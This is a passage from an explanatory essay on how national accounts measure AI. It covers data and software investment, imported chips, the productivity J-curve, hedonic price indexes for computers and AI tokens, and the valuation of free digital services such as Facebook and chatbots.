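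BEA's method for data allows for some productivity growth by subtracting a five-year average from two computing industries from the rise in costs. A sudden gain would still take years to be fully reflected in the estimates, as would the cost of the AI itself. If spending on AI raised the true ratio of total costs to labour costs from 2 to 3, a ten-year average would reach only 2.1 in the first year. In the example, measured investment would be $4.2 million, when the company had spent $6 million.

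Another weakness is that BEA applies the same shares of time to every year since 1997, although AI may change how people in an occupation spend their day. Occupations outside BEA's list have a share of zero, so if a marketing manager uses AI to build a customer database, the method doesn't count that work. Using fixed shares creates a problem similar to that of converting occupation counts with a single year's crosswalk.

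So far the problem is small for software. Private own-account software investment was $97 billion in 2024, or about 0.3% of GDP, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. A 60% fall in this investment would lower GDP by only about 0.2%. Its growth slowed from about 10% in both 2022 and 2023 to under 5% in 2024, but these figures don't distinguish between firms writing less software and firms writing it with fewer people.

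Counting data as investment would make GDP more vulnerable, because BEA's estimate of data investment is about nine times as large. AI could take over routine work in many of the relevant occupations, including bookkeeping, payroll and data entry clerks. If firms automated this work, statisticians could record a collapse in data investment even as firms collected more data than ever.

Coyle and Poquiz raise a related objection about creative work. A film or an advertising jingle can count as an asset, but if AI produces it for almost nothing, its cost is a poor measure of its value. Market prices are also hard to use, because there is no obvious unit for comparing songs. For training data, they suggest experiments to measure how much a dataset improves a model, or prices from data exchanges if these develop. Either would measure value better than payroll does, but neither could cover a whole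 economy yet. The sum-of-costs method is still the most practical, provided that agencies update the shares and deflators much more often.

### Data centres and imported chips

Investment in AI also includes buildings, servers and chips, which count towards GDP without any change in definition. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and GDP covers only domestic production:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

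Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre in Ohio with $6 billion of imported servers and chips. Investment rises by $10 billion (the gross contribution) and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion (the contribution net of imports). That $4 billion is the value of the American construction work, equipment and services. Statisticians subtract imports to remove foreign production that they have already included in investment, not because imports make the country poorer.

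Gross and net estimates of AI's contribution to recent growth differ widely. Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. His figure is gross and covers ordinary computers and office software as well as AI. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at close to zero, largely because much of the equipment was imported. Both estimates predate BEA's revisions of September 2026.

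The gross figure shows how much of the country's spending depends on the AI boom. The net figure better measures how much American production the boom directly supports, because if companies stopped building data centres, imports of chips would fall too. Neither shows what growth would have been without AI. Without the boom, some of the builders, electricity and finance would have gone to other projects, and the boom may also have raised share prices and consumer spending.

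Official data can't show how large AI's net contribution is. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA's detailed tables distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws but have no separate product category for AI. Trade statistics combine AI chips with other chips. In a 2019 government survey, 2,590 companies reported some spending on AI research, but the question has not been included consistently since.

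Highfill and her colleagues at BEA propose a satellite account for AI production. It would need a definition of AI, a list of the relevant products and an estimate of AI's share of each. For chips, they suggest using public company accounts, such as Nvidia's, or data from private research firms. Collecting new official data instead would take many years. Company revenue would need careful adjustment, since a firm can earn money in the United States from chips made in Asia. They also leave open whether the account should include data centre construction, which could change the total considerably.

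### The productivity J-curve

Companies that adopt AI also have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their data. National accounts record little of this work as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson's J-curve describes how this omission affects productivity figures, and he based his claim that the US had entered a "harvest phase" on it.

Suppose a company's staff work the same number of hours every year. In the second year they spend a tenth of their time reorganising the business around AI, and in the third they use the new system to produce more.

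| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $1,000 | $900 | $1,100 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Full output | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Measured productivity growth | | −10% | 22% |
| Productivity growth with full output | | 0% | 10% |

Measured productivity first falls and then rises sharply, in a J shape. The fall is false because staff were producing something that the statistics did not count. The later rise is partly real and partly a rebound from the false fall.

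For labour productivity, the error follows from the formula for capitalisation:

measured growth − true growth = s × (growth of recorded output − growth of unrecorded investment)

Here s is unrecorded investment as a share of full output. Official figures understate productivity growth while this investment is growing faster than recorded output, and overstate it when the investment slows down. TFP has an additional error, because the assets that firms have built up also contribute to production without appearing among the inputs. In simplified form:

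error in TFP growth ≈ (k × growth of unrecorded capital) − (s × growth of unrecorded investment)

The share of income that comes from the unrecorded capital is k. If k is 3% and s is 2%, and the investment grows by 40% while the capital grows by 10%, measured TFP growth is 0.5 percentage points too low. If the investment later stops growing while the capital still grows by 5%, measured TFP growth is 0.15 percentage points too high.

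Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied this idea to computers and software in a 2021 paper. They estimated that American TFP was 11.3% higher than official figures showed at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. The estimates did not yet show the later part of the curve, in which official figures overstate growth.

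Their result relies on share prices. If investors value a firm with many computers at far more than the computers cost, the method attributes the difference to unrecorded assets such as better organisation. But investors may also be paying for market power, or may be too optimistic. This is a serious weakness for measuring AI, because the method would count a bubble in AI shares as a large stock of unrecorded investment.

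BEA's estimates of investment in data provide a partial check that doesn't depend on share prices. Counting data as investment lowered average TFP growth for 2002-24 by 0.024 percentage points and raised output growth by about 0.07 points. Both changes are tiny compared with the swings people attribute to the J-curve. However, data is only one of the assets firms build when they adopt AI, and an average over 22 years could hide a fall followed by a rise.

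Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, 1.3 points above the ten-year average. If unrecorded investment were 2% of output, it would have had to fall by more than 60% in one year for measurement error alone to explain the difference. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, perhaps a real return on earlier investment in AI, as he believes, or the adjustment of overstaffed firms that CSIS describes.

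A harder problem is that the J-curve can seem to fit any result, since weak productivity can mean that firms are still investing and strong productivity can mean that they have begun to benefit. Testing the theory requires a measure of the hidden investment that doesn't depend on productivity or share prices. In its latest AI supplement, the Census Bureau asked firms how much they had invested in adapting their operations. If the Bureau repeated that question and linked the answers to later output, researchers could see whether the firms that invested most fell behind the others at first and then overtook them.

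## Price indexes and quality change, from computers to AI services

Spending on AI enters GDP in dollars, whether it counts as investment or consumption. Statisticians divide that spending by a deflator to get the volume of output. For a product that improves as quickly as AI, the choice of deflator can affect measured growth more than the spending does.

Suppose customers spend $100 million on AI translation in each of two years. The price of a correctly translated page falls from $1.00 in the first year to $0.10 in the second, so they get ten times as many pages in the second year.

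| | Year 1 | Year 2, using the price per page | Year 2, using the price of a subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Deflator | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Volume, in year 1 prices | $100 million | $1,000 million | $100 million |

A careful statistician could produce the figures in the last column. If customers pay a fixed monthly subscription, an index of subscription prices stays flat and measured real output excludes the extra pages. If the supplier's staff also worked the same hours, their measured productivity would rise tenfold only if the statistics counted those pages, and otherwise would not rise.

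### Matched models and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index holds quality constant by following the prices of the same products from one month to the next. A new product enters the comparison only in its second month, so the index misses any improvement it offered over older products when it went on sale.

A matched-model price index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, works well if better models force down the prices of old ones. In the 1990s, computers with Pentium I chips became cheaper when Pentium II machines arrived. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, cite a study in which a matched-model index of desktop computer prices fell by 30.6% a year between 1994 and 1998, almost the same as the 31.0% in an index that adjusted for quality. The method fails when sellers leave old prices unchanged and customers switch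 to a better model that costs the same.

A hedonic index estimates how much buyers pay for quality, and removes that from the change in price. In its simplest form it uses a regression on prices from two years:

ln(price) = a + b × quality + d × later year + error

The variable "later year" is 1 for prices from the second year and 0 for the first. The coefficient b measures how much prices rise with quality, and d is the price change that quality doesn't explain. If d is −0.51, the price at constant quality fell by 40%, because e^−0.51 is about 0.60. In practice, quality is measured with several variables. For photocopiers, BEA used copying speed, colour, the number of functions and the recommended volume of copies.

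Agencies can also combine the two methods, using a regression only when a model disappears. Wasshausen and Moulton, in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP*, give the example of a $1,000 laptop replaced by a $1,200 version that is 100 megahertz faster. If the regression values each megahertz at $3.50, the extra speed is worth $350. The new laptop's adjusted price is then $850, so the measured price falls 15% instead of rising 20%. Without a regression, BLS can ask the manufacturer what the improvement is worth, which is more subjective.

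### Computers in the US accounts

Until December 1985, BEA had no acceptable price index for computers, so it assumed their prices never changed. It then introduced hedonic indexes developed with IBM and later extended them back to 1959. Wasshausen and Moulton report that the price of computers and related equipment bought as investment fell by an average of 16.9% a year between 1959 and 2005. At that rate, a dollar bought about 5,000 times as much computing in 2005 as in 1959.

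When American growth picked up in the late 1990s, some commentators suspected that the new price indexes had created the boom. Landefeld and Grimm, who worked at BEA, tested this by comparing BEA's index with a crude average price per computer. In 1995-99 the average price of a personal computer fell by 7.7% a year, while BEA's index fell by 33.3% a year. Computers were such a small part of the economy that this difference added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual GDP growth, which averaged 4.2%. The adjusted series also went back to 1959, so its introduction had not caused a break in the 1990s.

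They add that a faster-falling price index would have almost no effect on GDP in a country that imports its computers, because real imports would rise along with real investment.

Feenstra and Knittel argue in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that hedonic indexes may overstate the fall in computer prices, because a computer's efficiency depends on software that changes during the machine's life. A language model's usefulness also depends on the software around it.

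### The Boskin Commission

Computers were an unusually clear case, since buyers could compare speed and memory. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission, chaired by the economist Michael Boskin, to examine bias in the whole consumer price index (CPI). The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, gives the breakdown:

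| Source of bias | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Missed quality improvements and late inclusion of new products | 0.60 |
| Shoppers switching between similar items, such as brands | 0.25 |
| Shoppers switching between broader categories | 0.15 |
| Shoppers moving to cheaper stores | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.10 |

The CPI affects measured output as well as pensions. Eldridge (1999) calculated that BLS used CPI components in constructing about 57% of the output measure in its business productivity statistics. If those components had the average quality bias of 0.60 percentage points, they lowered measured productivity growth by about a third of a percentage point a year.

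The estimate for quality was the most disputed part of the total. BLS already made large adjustments for quality, and an article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought these might be too generous. Later research didn't settle the matter. Moulton cites a 2006 review in which Robert Gordon, a member of the commission, accepted that the commission might have overstated the quality bias, and a 2009 study that found a bias for durable goods twice the commission's figure. In 1999, BLS changed a formula and largely removed the bias from consumers switching between similar items. Moulton put the remaining total at about 0.85 points in 2018, so the quality problem had hardly changed in two decades.

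A steady bias of this kind makes measured growth too low every year, but it can't explain why growth speeds up or slows down. AI could increase the bias if it improves many services at once and agencies record little of the improvement.

The commission also described an expensive break in series. In 1985 BLS changed how it measured housing in the version of the CPI used to set Social Security payments, replacing house prices and mortgage rates with the rent that owners would pay for their own homes. It did not revise earlier years, when the old method had overstated inflation, so the index remained 4.7% higher than a consistent series would have been. The Treasury estimated that the resulting increase in pensions had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996, including interest.

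### The UK's telecoms deflator

The definition of Britain's deflator for telecoms services became obsolete when people began to use their phones mainly for data. About two-thirds of the deflator came from consumer prices, including those of telephone equipment, and the rest from a business price index that covered calls and texts but left out broadband and mobile data. *Telecoms Deflators* (Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues, 2022) reports that data use rose by 2,300% between 2010 and 2017, while the industry's measured real value added fell by 8%.

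Abdirahman and colleagues calculated several alternatives. The last column below shows what each implies for an industry whose revenue stays the same.

| Deflator | Price change, 2010-17 | Volume in 2017 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Official index at the time | +3% | 97 |
| Improved index with broadband and mobile data | −51% | 204 |
| Three further versions | −64% to −85% | 278 to 667 |
| Price per byte | −96% | 2,500 |

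The price per byte treats calls, texts and video as one product, the transport of data. A text message costs far more per byte than the same words sent through WhatsApp, so a customer who switches gets a large price cut. An index that tracks the prices of texts and data separately misses this saving. But the price per byte also treats a byte of video as equal to a byte of an urgent message, which few customers would accept. The faster-falling versions in the table give more weight to data volume and less to the revenue from each service.

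ONS adopted one of the three further versions in 2021. This version added broadband and mobile data, and divided line rental among the services on a fixed line according to their revenue. Abdirahman and colleagues had preferred to divide it by volume because, they argued, revenue shares reflect companies' accounting more than customers' choices. Total Telecom's *ONS error sees growth of telecoms sector grossly underestimated for 20 years* reported that the estimate of the fall in prices since the 1990s changed from about 50% to about 95%. For the same revenue, the old estimate implies that output doubled, and the new one that it rose twentyfold.

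ONS (2021) raised its estimate of growth in telecoms output per hour from 5.7% a year to over 25%. Its estimate of GDP growth for 2010-19 rose from 1.8% to 2.0% a year, and ONS attributes part of that increase to a new survey of financial firms. The effect on GDP was small because other businesses use much of the telecoms industry's output as an intermediate input. ONS had also begun to use double deflation, which applies one price index to an industry's output and another to its inputs.

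Suppose a bank produces £100 million of services and buys £5 million of telecoms, so its value added is £95 million. The next year its output and its telecoms bill are the same, but telecoms prices have halved. In the first year's prices, the bank has used £10 million of telecoms, so its real value added has fallen to £90 million. The new deflator therefore moved growth from industries that use telecoms to the industry that supplies them.

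A fast-falling deflator for AI services could likewise make the firms that buy them, such as accountants and law firms, appear less productive. Statisticians would record these firms as using more AI, which would lower their measured productivity unless their own deflators also reflected any improvement in what they sold. In a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, the extra inputs would be imports, so the more realistic AI deflator could lower measured GDP growth.

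### How agencies price software and AI today

Official methods for software are much less developed than those for computers. BEA had hedonic indexes for spreadsheets and word processors, but its data covered only 1985-93. Wasshausen and Moulton explain that BEA used a matched-model index with a fixed bias correction for later years.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that BLS uses matched models for software in the CPI, with no hedonic adjustment. In 2023, BLS economists published hedonic models for cloud computing that measured quality by a provider's own performance tests or by the characteristics of its processors, but presented them as an exploration of what the agency might do. AI services have no product category of their own, so they share the deflators of broader groups such as software and data processing.

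Zhu estimated what a matched-model index would miss, using 21,024 list prices for AI models that companies sell to software developers. These companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one measure of capability and used that measure as the quality variable in a hedonic regression. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 7% a year in the matched-model index and by about 40% a year in the hedonic index.

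Average list prices rose slightly over the period. The whole hedonic decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about 10% a year to one of nearly 60%. But at almost any rate in that range, the standard official method would miss part of the improvement.

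### An AI economy growing by 2,600% a year

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026, Peterson Institute Working Paper 26-9) estimates AI's real output by treating American AI as a separate island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services to it. The island's value added, which the paper calls AI GDP, was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it grew by about 145% in dollars that year and by about 2,660% after adjustment for quality. Both growth rates were much the same in 2024.

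They begin with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. They use the mix of installed chips to work out how many hours each type ran, then multiply those hours by its hourly rental price. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assume that half went on training and research and half on inference (running finished models for users). They then estimate the revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference.

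| Part of AI GDP, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The dollar total is rough but fairly robust. It assumes that inference takes half of the companies' computing, though nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. The total would be about $233 billion if the share were 30% and about $268 billion if it were 70%. A separate estimate based on chip sales is broadly similar, after allowing for its worldwide coverage.

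The growth rate depends on the deflators. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. They grouped models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the lowest price in each tier. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. Models' answers also became 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers, equivalent to a price decline of 94%. For training, they relied on an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year.

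AI GDP in dollars was 2.4 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. The other elevenfold increase comes from the price adjustment. Applying Zhu's indexes to the whole of AI GDP shows how sensitive the result is:

| Price index | Annual price change | Growth in real AI GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No price change | 0% | 145% |
| Zhu, matched-model | −7% | about 160% |
| Zhu, hedonic | −40% | about 310% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% for inference | about 2,660% |

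This comparison is rough because Zhu's indexes don't cover training and run to July 2026. Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had overstated the quality gains somewhat, and the third row supports that argument but not the 2,660% figure.

### Whether tokens and benchmarks measure value

A token has the same weakness as a byte. Users want a bug fixed or a contract checked, and what they pay for that is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price halves but the model uses twice as many tokens to reason through the problem, the customer saves nothing. Korinek and McKelvey's adjustment for longer answers corrects for this only on average. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data did not establish any decline at constant quality. That test was weak because it applied token counts from the summer of 2026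 to all earlier months. Other researchers cited by Zhu estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Benchmark scores are a better guide to quality than tokens, but buyers don't treat models with equal scores as equally good. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the source of the OpenRouter prices, found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models consistently accounted for less than 30% of the tokens. Many customers were paying about ten times as much for something the benchmarks didn't capture. An index based on the cheapest model in each tier therefore leaves out the higher prices that many users choose to pay.

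The price of performance equal to that of the best 2023 models fell by a factor of about 1,000, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant as they moved to better models. Those customers evidently thought the improvement was worth paying for, so a deflator based on the average price would miss a real gain. But Demirer and colleagues also found that most use was well below the highest level of intelligence available. A model that can solve harder mathematics problems may be no improvement for someone who uses it to translate menus.

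Using benchmarks in a price index raises another problem. Zhu found signs that newer models may have seen the answers to six tests during training. Removing those tests barely changed the ranking of models but roughly halved the estimated rate of price decline under two of the three statistical methods. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which can change even when the ranking does not.

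Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the gap between benchmarks and economic value. They calculate that the measured improvement would have added two percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that official GDP omits that much. Their table values AI GDP for 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, about as much as the entire American economy produces. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure can't be compared with ordinary GDP.

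Their estimate is most useful as a measure of capacity, the amount of AI work that the country's computers could do at a given standard, but it is a poor guide to what that work was worth. Korinek, who also works at the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, and McKelvey expect capacity to matter more if AI becomes a close substitute for human labour. The price of AI work might then fall more slowly, and growth in capacity would show up more directly in GDP.

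### Public services with no price

A state school or a benefits office usually charges nothing, so there is no price to adjust for quality. Statisticians have often measured the output of such services by their inputs, mainly staff, which hides gains in efficiency. In 2000, Landefeld and Grimm estimated that about 20% of US GDP, including some private services, still relied on input or cost measures.

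Suppose AI helps a benefits office to decide more claims with fewer people:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 60 |
| Claims decided | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Output measured by staff (index) | 100 | 60 |
| Productivity measured by staff (index) | 100 | 100 |
| Output measured by claims (index) | 100 | 120 |
| Productivity measured by claims (index) | 100 | 200 |

An input-based measure shows the office producing 40% less, with no gain in productivity. If the office had kept all its staff and decided 200,000 claims, the same measure would have shown no change in output. A government that used AI to cut its workforce would therefore lower measured GDP, even if the public received a better service.

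Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to avoid this. Since 1998 its statisticians have measured many public services directly, by counting hospital treatments and pupils, for example, and in 2005 an official review led by the economist Tony Atkinson recommended adjusting the counts for quality. The ONS kept these direct measures when it introduced double deflation in 2021. Direct measures don't work for every service. Nobody has found a good unit for counting defence, for example, so statisticians still measure its output by its inputs.

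Direct counts would show the benefits office's improvement correctly, but they can mislead when AI makes an activity unnecessary. In an example from Coyle and Poquiz, a chatbot assesses patients accurately, and recorded output falls although patients do just as well. If a doctors' surgery has 1,000 appointments a week and a chatbot safely deals with 200 of them, the appointment count falls by 20%. If staff hours fall by only 10%, measured productivity drops by about 11%.

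Counting the chatbot's consultations as appointments would correct this case but overstate output in others, because people may ask a free chatbot about complaints they would never have taken to a doctor. Coyle and Poquiz would prefer to measure outcomes, such as whether patients recover. That is closer to what the public wants from a health service, but statisticians would have to separate the effect of treatment from the effects of patients' changing age, income and habits.

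## Free digital services and the boundary of GDP

A patient who asks a free chatbot about a rash gets advice that might once have cost money, but GDP leaves it out because it records only what people spend. A better price index can't correct this, because zero spending divided by any deflator is still zero. Statisticians would have to decide whether free services belong in GDP and, if so, how to value them.

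### Who pays for a free service

The money spent running free digital services enters the national accounts, but seldom as household consumption of those services. Suppose a biscuit maker sells $100 million of biscuits and pays a search engine $5 million for advertising. Advertising is an intermediate input, so, leaving other inputs aside, the biscuit maker's value added is $95 million and the search engine's is $5 million. GDP is $100 million, all of it household spending on biscuits. If searches doubled the next year and the advertising budget stayed the same, GDP would not change.

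Other services rely on paying customers for funding. When a household buys a chatbot subscription, the whole fee counts as that household's consumption, even if part of it covers the cost of serving free users, as Coyle and Poquiz suggest it may. A business's subscription counts as an intermediate input, like other AI services that firms rent.

Investors may also pay for a free service. Suppose an AI developer with no revenue pays its staff $20 million to run a free chatbot and buys $30 million of electricity and computing. Its value added is minus $30 million, because it has bought inputs and sold nothing. Its suppliers together add $30 million, which offsets this. Unless some of the work counts as investment in software or research, a service that cost $50 million adds nothing to GDP, however many people use it.

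### Replacing a translator

GDP can fall when a free service replaces a paid one. Suppose households pay a translator $50,000 a year to translate 1,000 family documents. A chatbot then does the job equally well for free, so they translate 3,000 a year.

| | Paid translator | Free chatbot, translator finds no other work | Free chatbot, translator teaches languages instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents translated | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
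| Spending on translation | $50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending on lessons | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | $50,000 | 0 | $50,000 |

In the second column, GDP falls by $50,000, although households have three times as many translations. GDP correctly records the translator's lost income but omits the households' gain. In the third column, households spend their savings on language lessons, so GDP stays the same, but it still leaves out all 3,000 translations.

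The result is different if the customer is a business. A publisher that stops paying a translator $50,000 has lower costs, so its value added rises by as much as the translator's falls. GDP doesn't change as long as the publisher's sales stay the same. If the publisher's staff use the free chatbot to produce more books, GDP includes the extra books and measured productivity rises. GDP therefore leaves out much more of the benefit of free AI at home than at work.

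Similar replacements happened long before chatbots. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) cite Wikipedia replacing printed encyclopedias and streaming replacing CDs. An industry's revenue can shrink while its customers get more choice and better quality.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Economists measure what a buyer gains from a purchase as consumer surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the actual price. Someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 gains $30. For a free service, the surplus is the full amount the user would be willing to pay.

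Economists usually estimate what a service is worth to its users from how sales respond to prices, which is impossible if the price is always zero. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues instead offered each of a group of American Facebook users a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to give up the site for a month. They told users that they would pick one respondent in 200 at random and carry out that person's choice, checking online that anyone who had accepted stayed away. A user who valued the month at $50 would lose out by accepting $40 or refusing $60, so it was in people's interest to answer honestly.

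One answer doesn't show what Facebook is worth to that person, only whether it is worth more or less than the offer. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount:

share accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(offer)))

The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−a ÷ b). For example, if a is −3.9 and b is 1, the median is about $49. The actual estimates for Facebook were $48 in 2016 (95% confidence interval $32 to $72) and $38 in 2017 ($27 to $52). The intervals overlap too much to show whether Facebook's value fell.

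The researchers also asked a much larger sample of American internet users hypothetical questions about giving up whole categories of service for a year.

| Category | Median sum required to give it up for a year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

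*The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the figure for search engines hard to believe. The figures for social media are hard to reconcile. The median Facebook user valued Facebook alone at $38 a month, or about $450 a year, yet people wanted only $322 a year to give up all social media. The $322 comes from a survey of hypothetical choices that included people who hardly use social media, which may explain part of the difference.

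### GDP-B

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019), in *GDP-B*, use such experiments to extend GDP, with the B standing for "benefits". The simpler of their two methods adds the value of the free service to GDP in dollars:

total income = GDP + (annual value per user × number of users)

The two years of Facebook experiments together gave a median valuation of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. With 202 million American users, Facebook was worth $102 billion to them in 2017, and counting that value raised total income from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. In 2003, Facebook didn't exist, so there was nothing to add. After adjustment for inflation, counting Facebook raised growth over the 14 years from 28.8% to 29.5%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

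The second method also includes what people gained when a service became available that they previously couldn't get at any price. It requires a reservation price, the price at which nobody would have wanted the service. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated this price by extending a straight line through the experimental results to the point where no one would keep Facebook, which gave $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars. By this method, Facebook added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth.

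The estimated welfare gain of $231 billion excludes the results for the lowest and highest offers, $1 and $1,000, because a few careless answers there could distort the line. Including those offers raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the estimated gain to just over $1 trillion. The second method is closer to the economic theory of new products, but its result depends heavily on a few people who refuse very large sums.

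Facebook's contribution may also be modest compared with that of other digital goods. Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025) quotes a later version of the paper, which estimates that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth.

### Whether the valuations are credible

The experiments measure willingness to accept, which is the least people would take to give something up. Willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get it, is usually lower. A student with $100 to spare can't pay more than that for a year of search, but could turn down $5,000 to go without it for a year. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already have. They add that people asked what they would pay for a free service may give a low figure because they object to being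 charged.

Their estimates depend heavily on the method. In a separate experiment, people repeatedly chose the best and worst options from lists that mixed losing a service with losing part of their salary. They rated a year without search engines as worse than earning $500 less, but not as bad as earning $1,000 less. Even $1,000 is less than 6% of the $17,530 in the other survey. The two methods ranked services in a similar order, so the experiments are much better evidence of which services people value most than of how many dollars to add to GDP.

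Another objection is that the values of separate services may not add up to their combined value. The eight categories in the table sum to about $32,000 a year, yet in the ranking experiment people rated a year without the internet as less bad than earning $5,000 less. Adding separate values can count the same benefit twice, since someone who loses search also loses some of the use of online shopping. It can also miss a benefit, since users of two equally good messaging apps may give up either one for almost nothing but want a large sum to give up both.

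Network effects make free digital services harder to value. In a Dutch university laboratory, the median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only €0.18 to give up Skype, although 71% of participants used Skype. They relied on WhatsApp because everyone they knew used it. If the whole group could have switched to another app together, each person would have lost much less. Applied to 10 million Dutch users, the WhatsApp figure would add 4.1 percentage points a year to GDP-B growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the laboratory sample wasn't representative and present the calculation only to show the possible scale.

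In defence of the totals, they note that the sum for the eight categories is close to a separate estimate based on device prices and data use. They also argue that changes in value matter more than levels, and that a constant bias cancels out when changes are measured. This answers the objection about bias but not the one about noise. The median valuation of search engines rose by $2,770 between 2016 and 2017, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A real gain of that size for 200 million users would be worth about $550 billion, or nearly 3% of GDP, in one year.

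The most basic objection is that GDP was never meant to measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who helped create the American national accounts, warned in 1934 against using it that way. Paid products also have consumer surplus that GDP leaves out. In the ranking experiment, people rated a year without a toilet at home as worse than earning $20,000 less, which is far more than a toilet costs. Adding the surplus from Facebook to GDP but not the surplus from plumbing would exaggerate the importance of digital services.

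Brynjolfsson and his colleagues accept that GDP measures production and propose their figures as a supplement. They argue that the same experiments could also cover paid goods, and that it is "better to be approximately correct than precisely wrong". This is reasonable for a separate measure of welfare, but merging the figures into GDP would make GDP depend on survey answers that can differ more than seventeenfold between methods.

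### The missing output after 2004

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. Smartphones and social networks spread in the same period, and some economists suspected that growth had continued in forms that GDP missed. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing for this to explain the whole slowdown:

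missing output = GDP × ((1 + fall in quarterly productivity growth)^quarters − 1)

Quarterly growth was 0.324 percentage points lower over 43 quarters than before the slowdown. With GDP at $18.06 trillion, the missing output was about $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person. Unmeasured benefits had to have grown by that amount since 2004 to explain the slowdown, because those GDP was already missing in 2004 can't account for a later fall in growth.

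Syverson then tested four implications of the mismeasurement explanation:

| If mismeasurement explained the slowdown | Syverson's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity should have slowed more in countries that make or use more digital technology | About 30 advanced economies showed no such relationship |
| Estimates of the internet's benefits should come close to $2.7 trillion | The largest was about a third of that, and most were a tenth or less |
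| The corrected growth of digital industries should be plausible | Their productivity would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years |
| National income should exceed GDP because firms pay workers to make free products | It did, but the gap opened in 1998 and came from profits, not wages |

The last test relies on the accounting rule that national income and GDP should be equal. Statisticians estimate the two from different sources, so wages paid for making free products might appear in income but not in output. Syverson considers none of the four tests conclusive alone. Together they make it very hard to attribute more than a small part of the slowdown to free services.

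Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, calculated that business-sector output would have been $3 trillion higher in 2015, in 2009 prices, if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. They corrected the productivity figures by adjusting the prices of computers, communications equipment and software and by counting more intangible investment. The corrections raised productivity growth after 2004, but they made the slowdown slightly larger because they raised growth even more for 1995-2004, when the United States made far more of its own computers.

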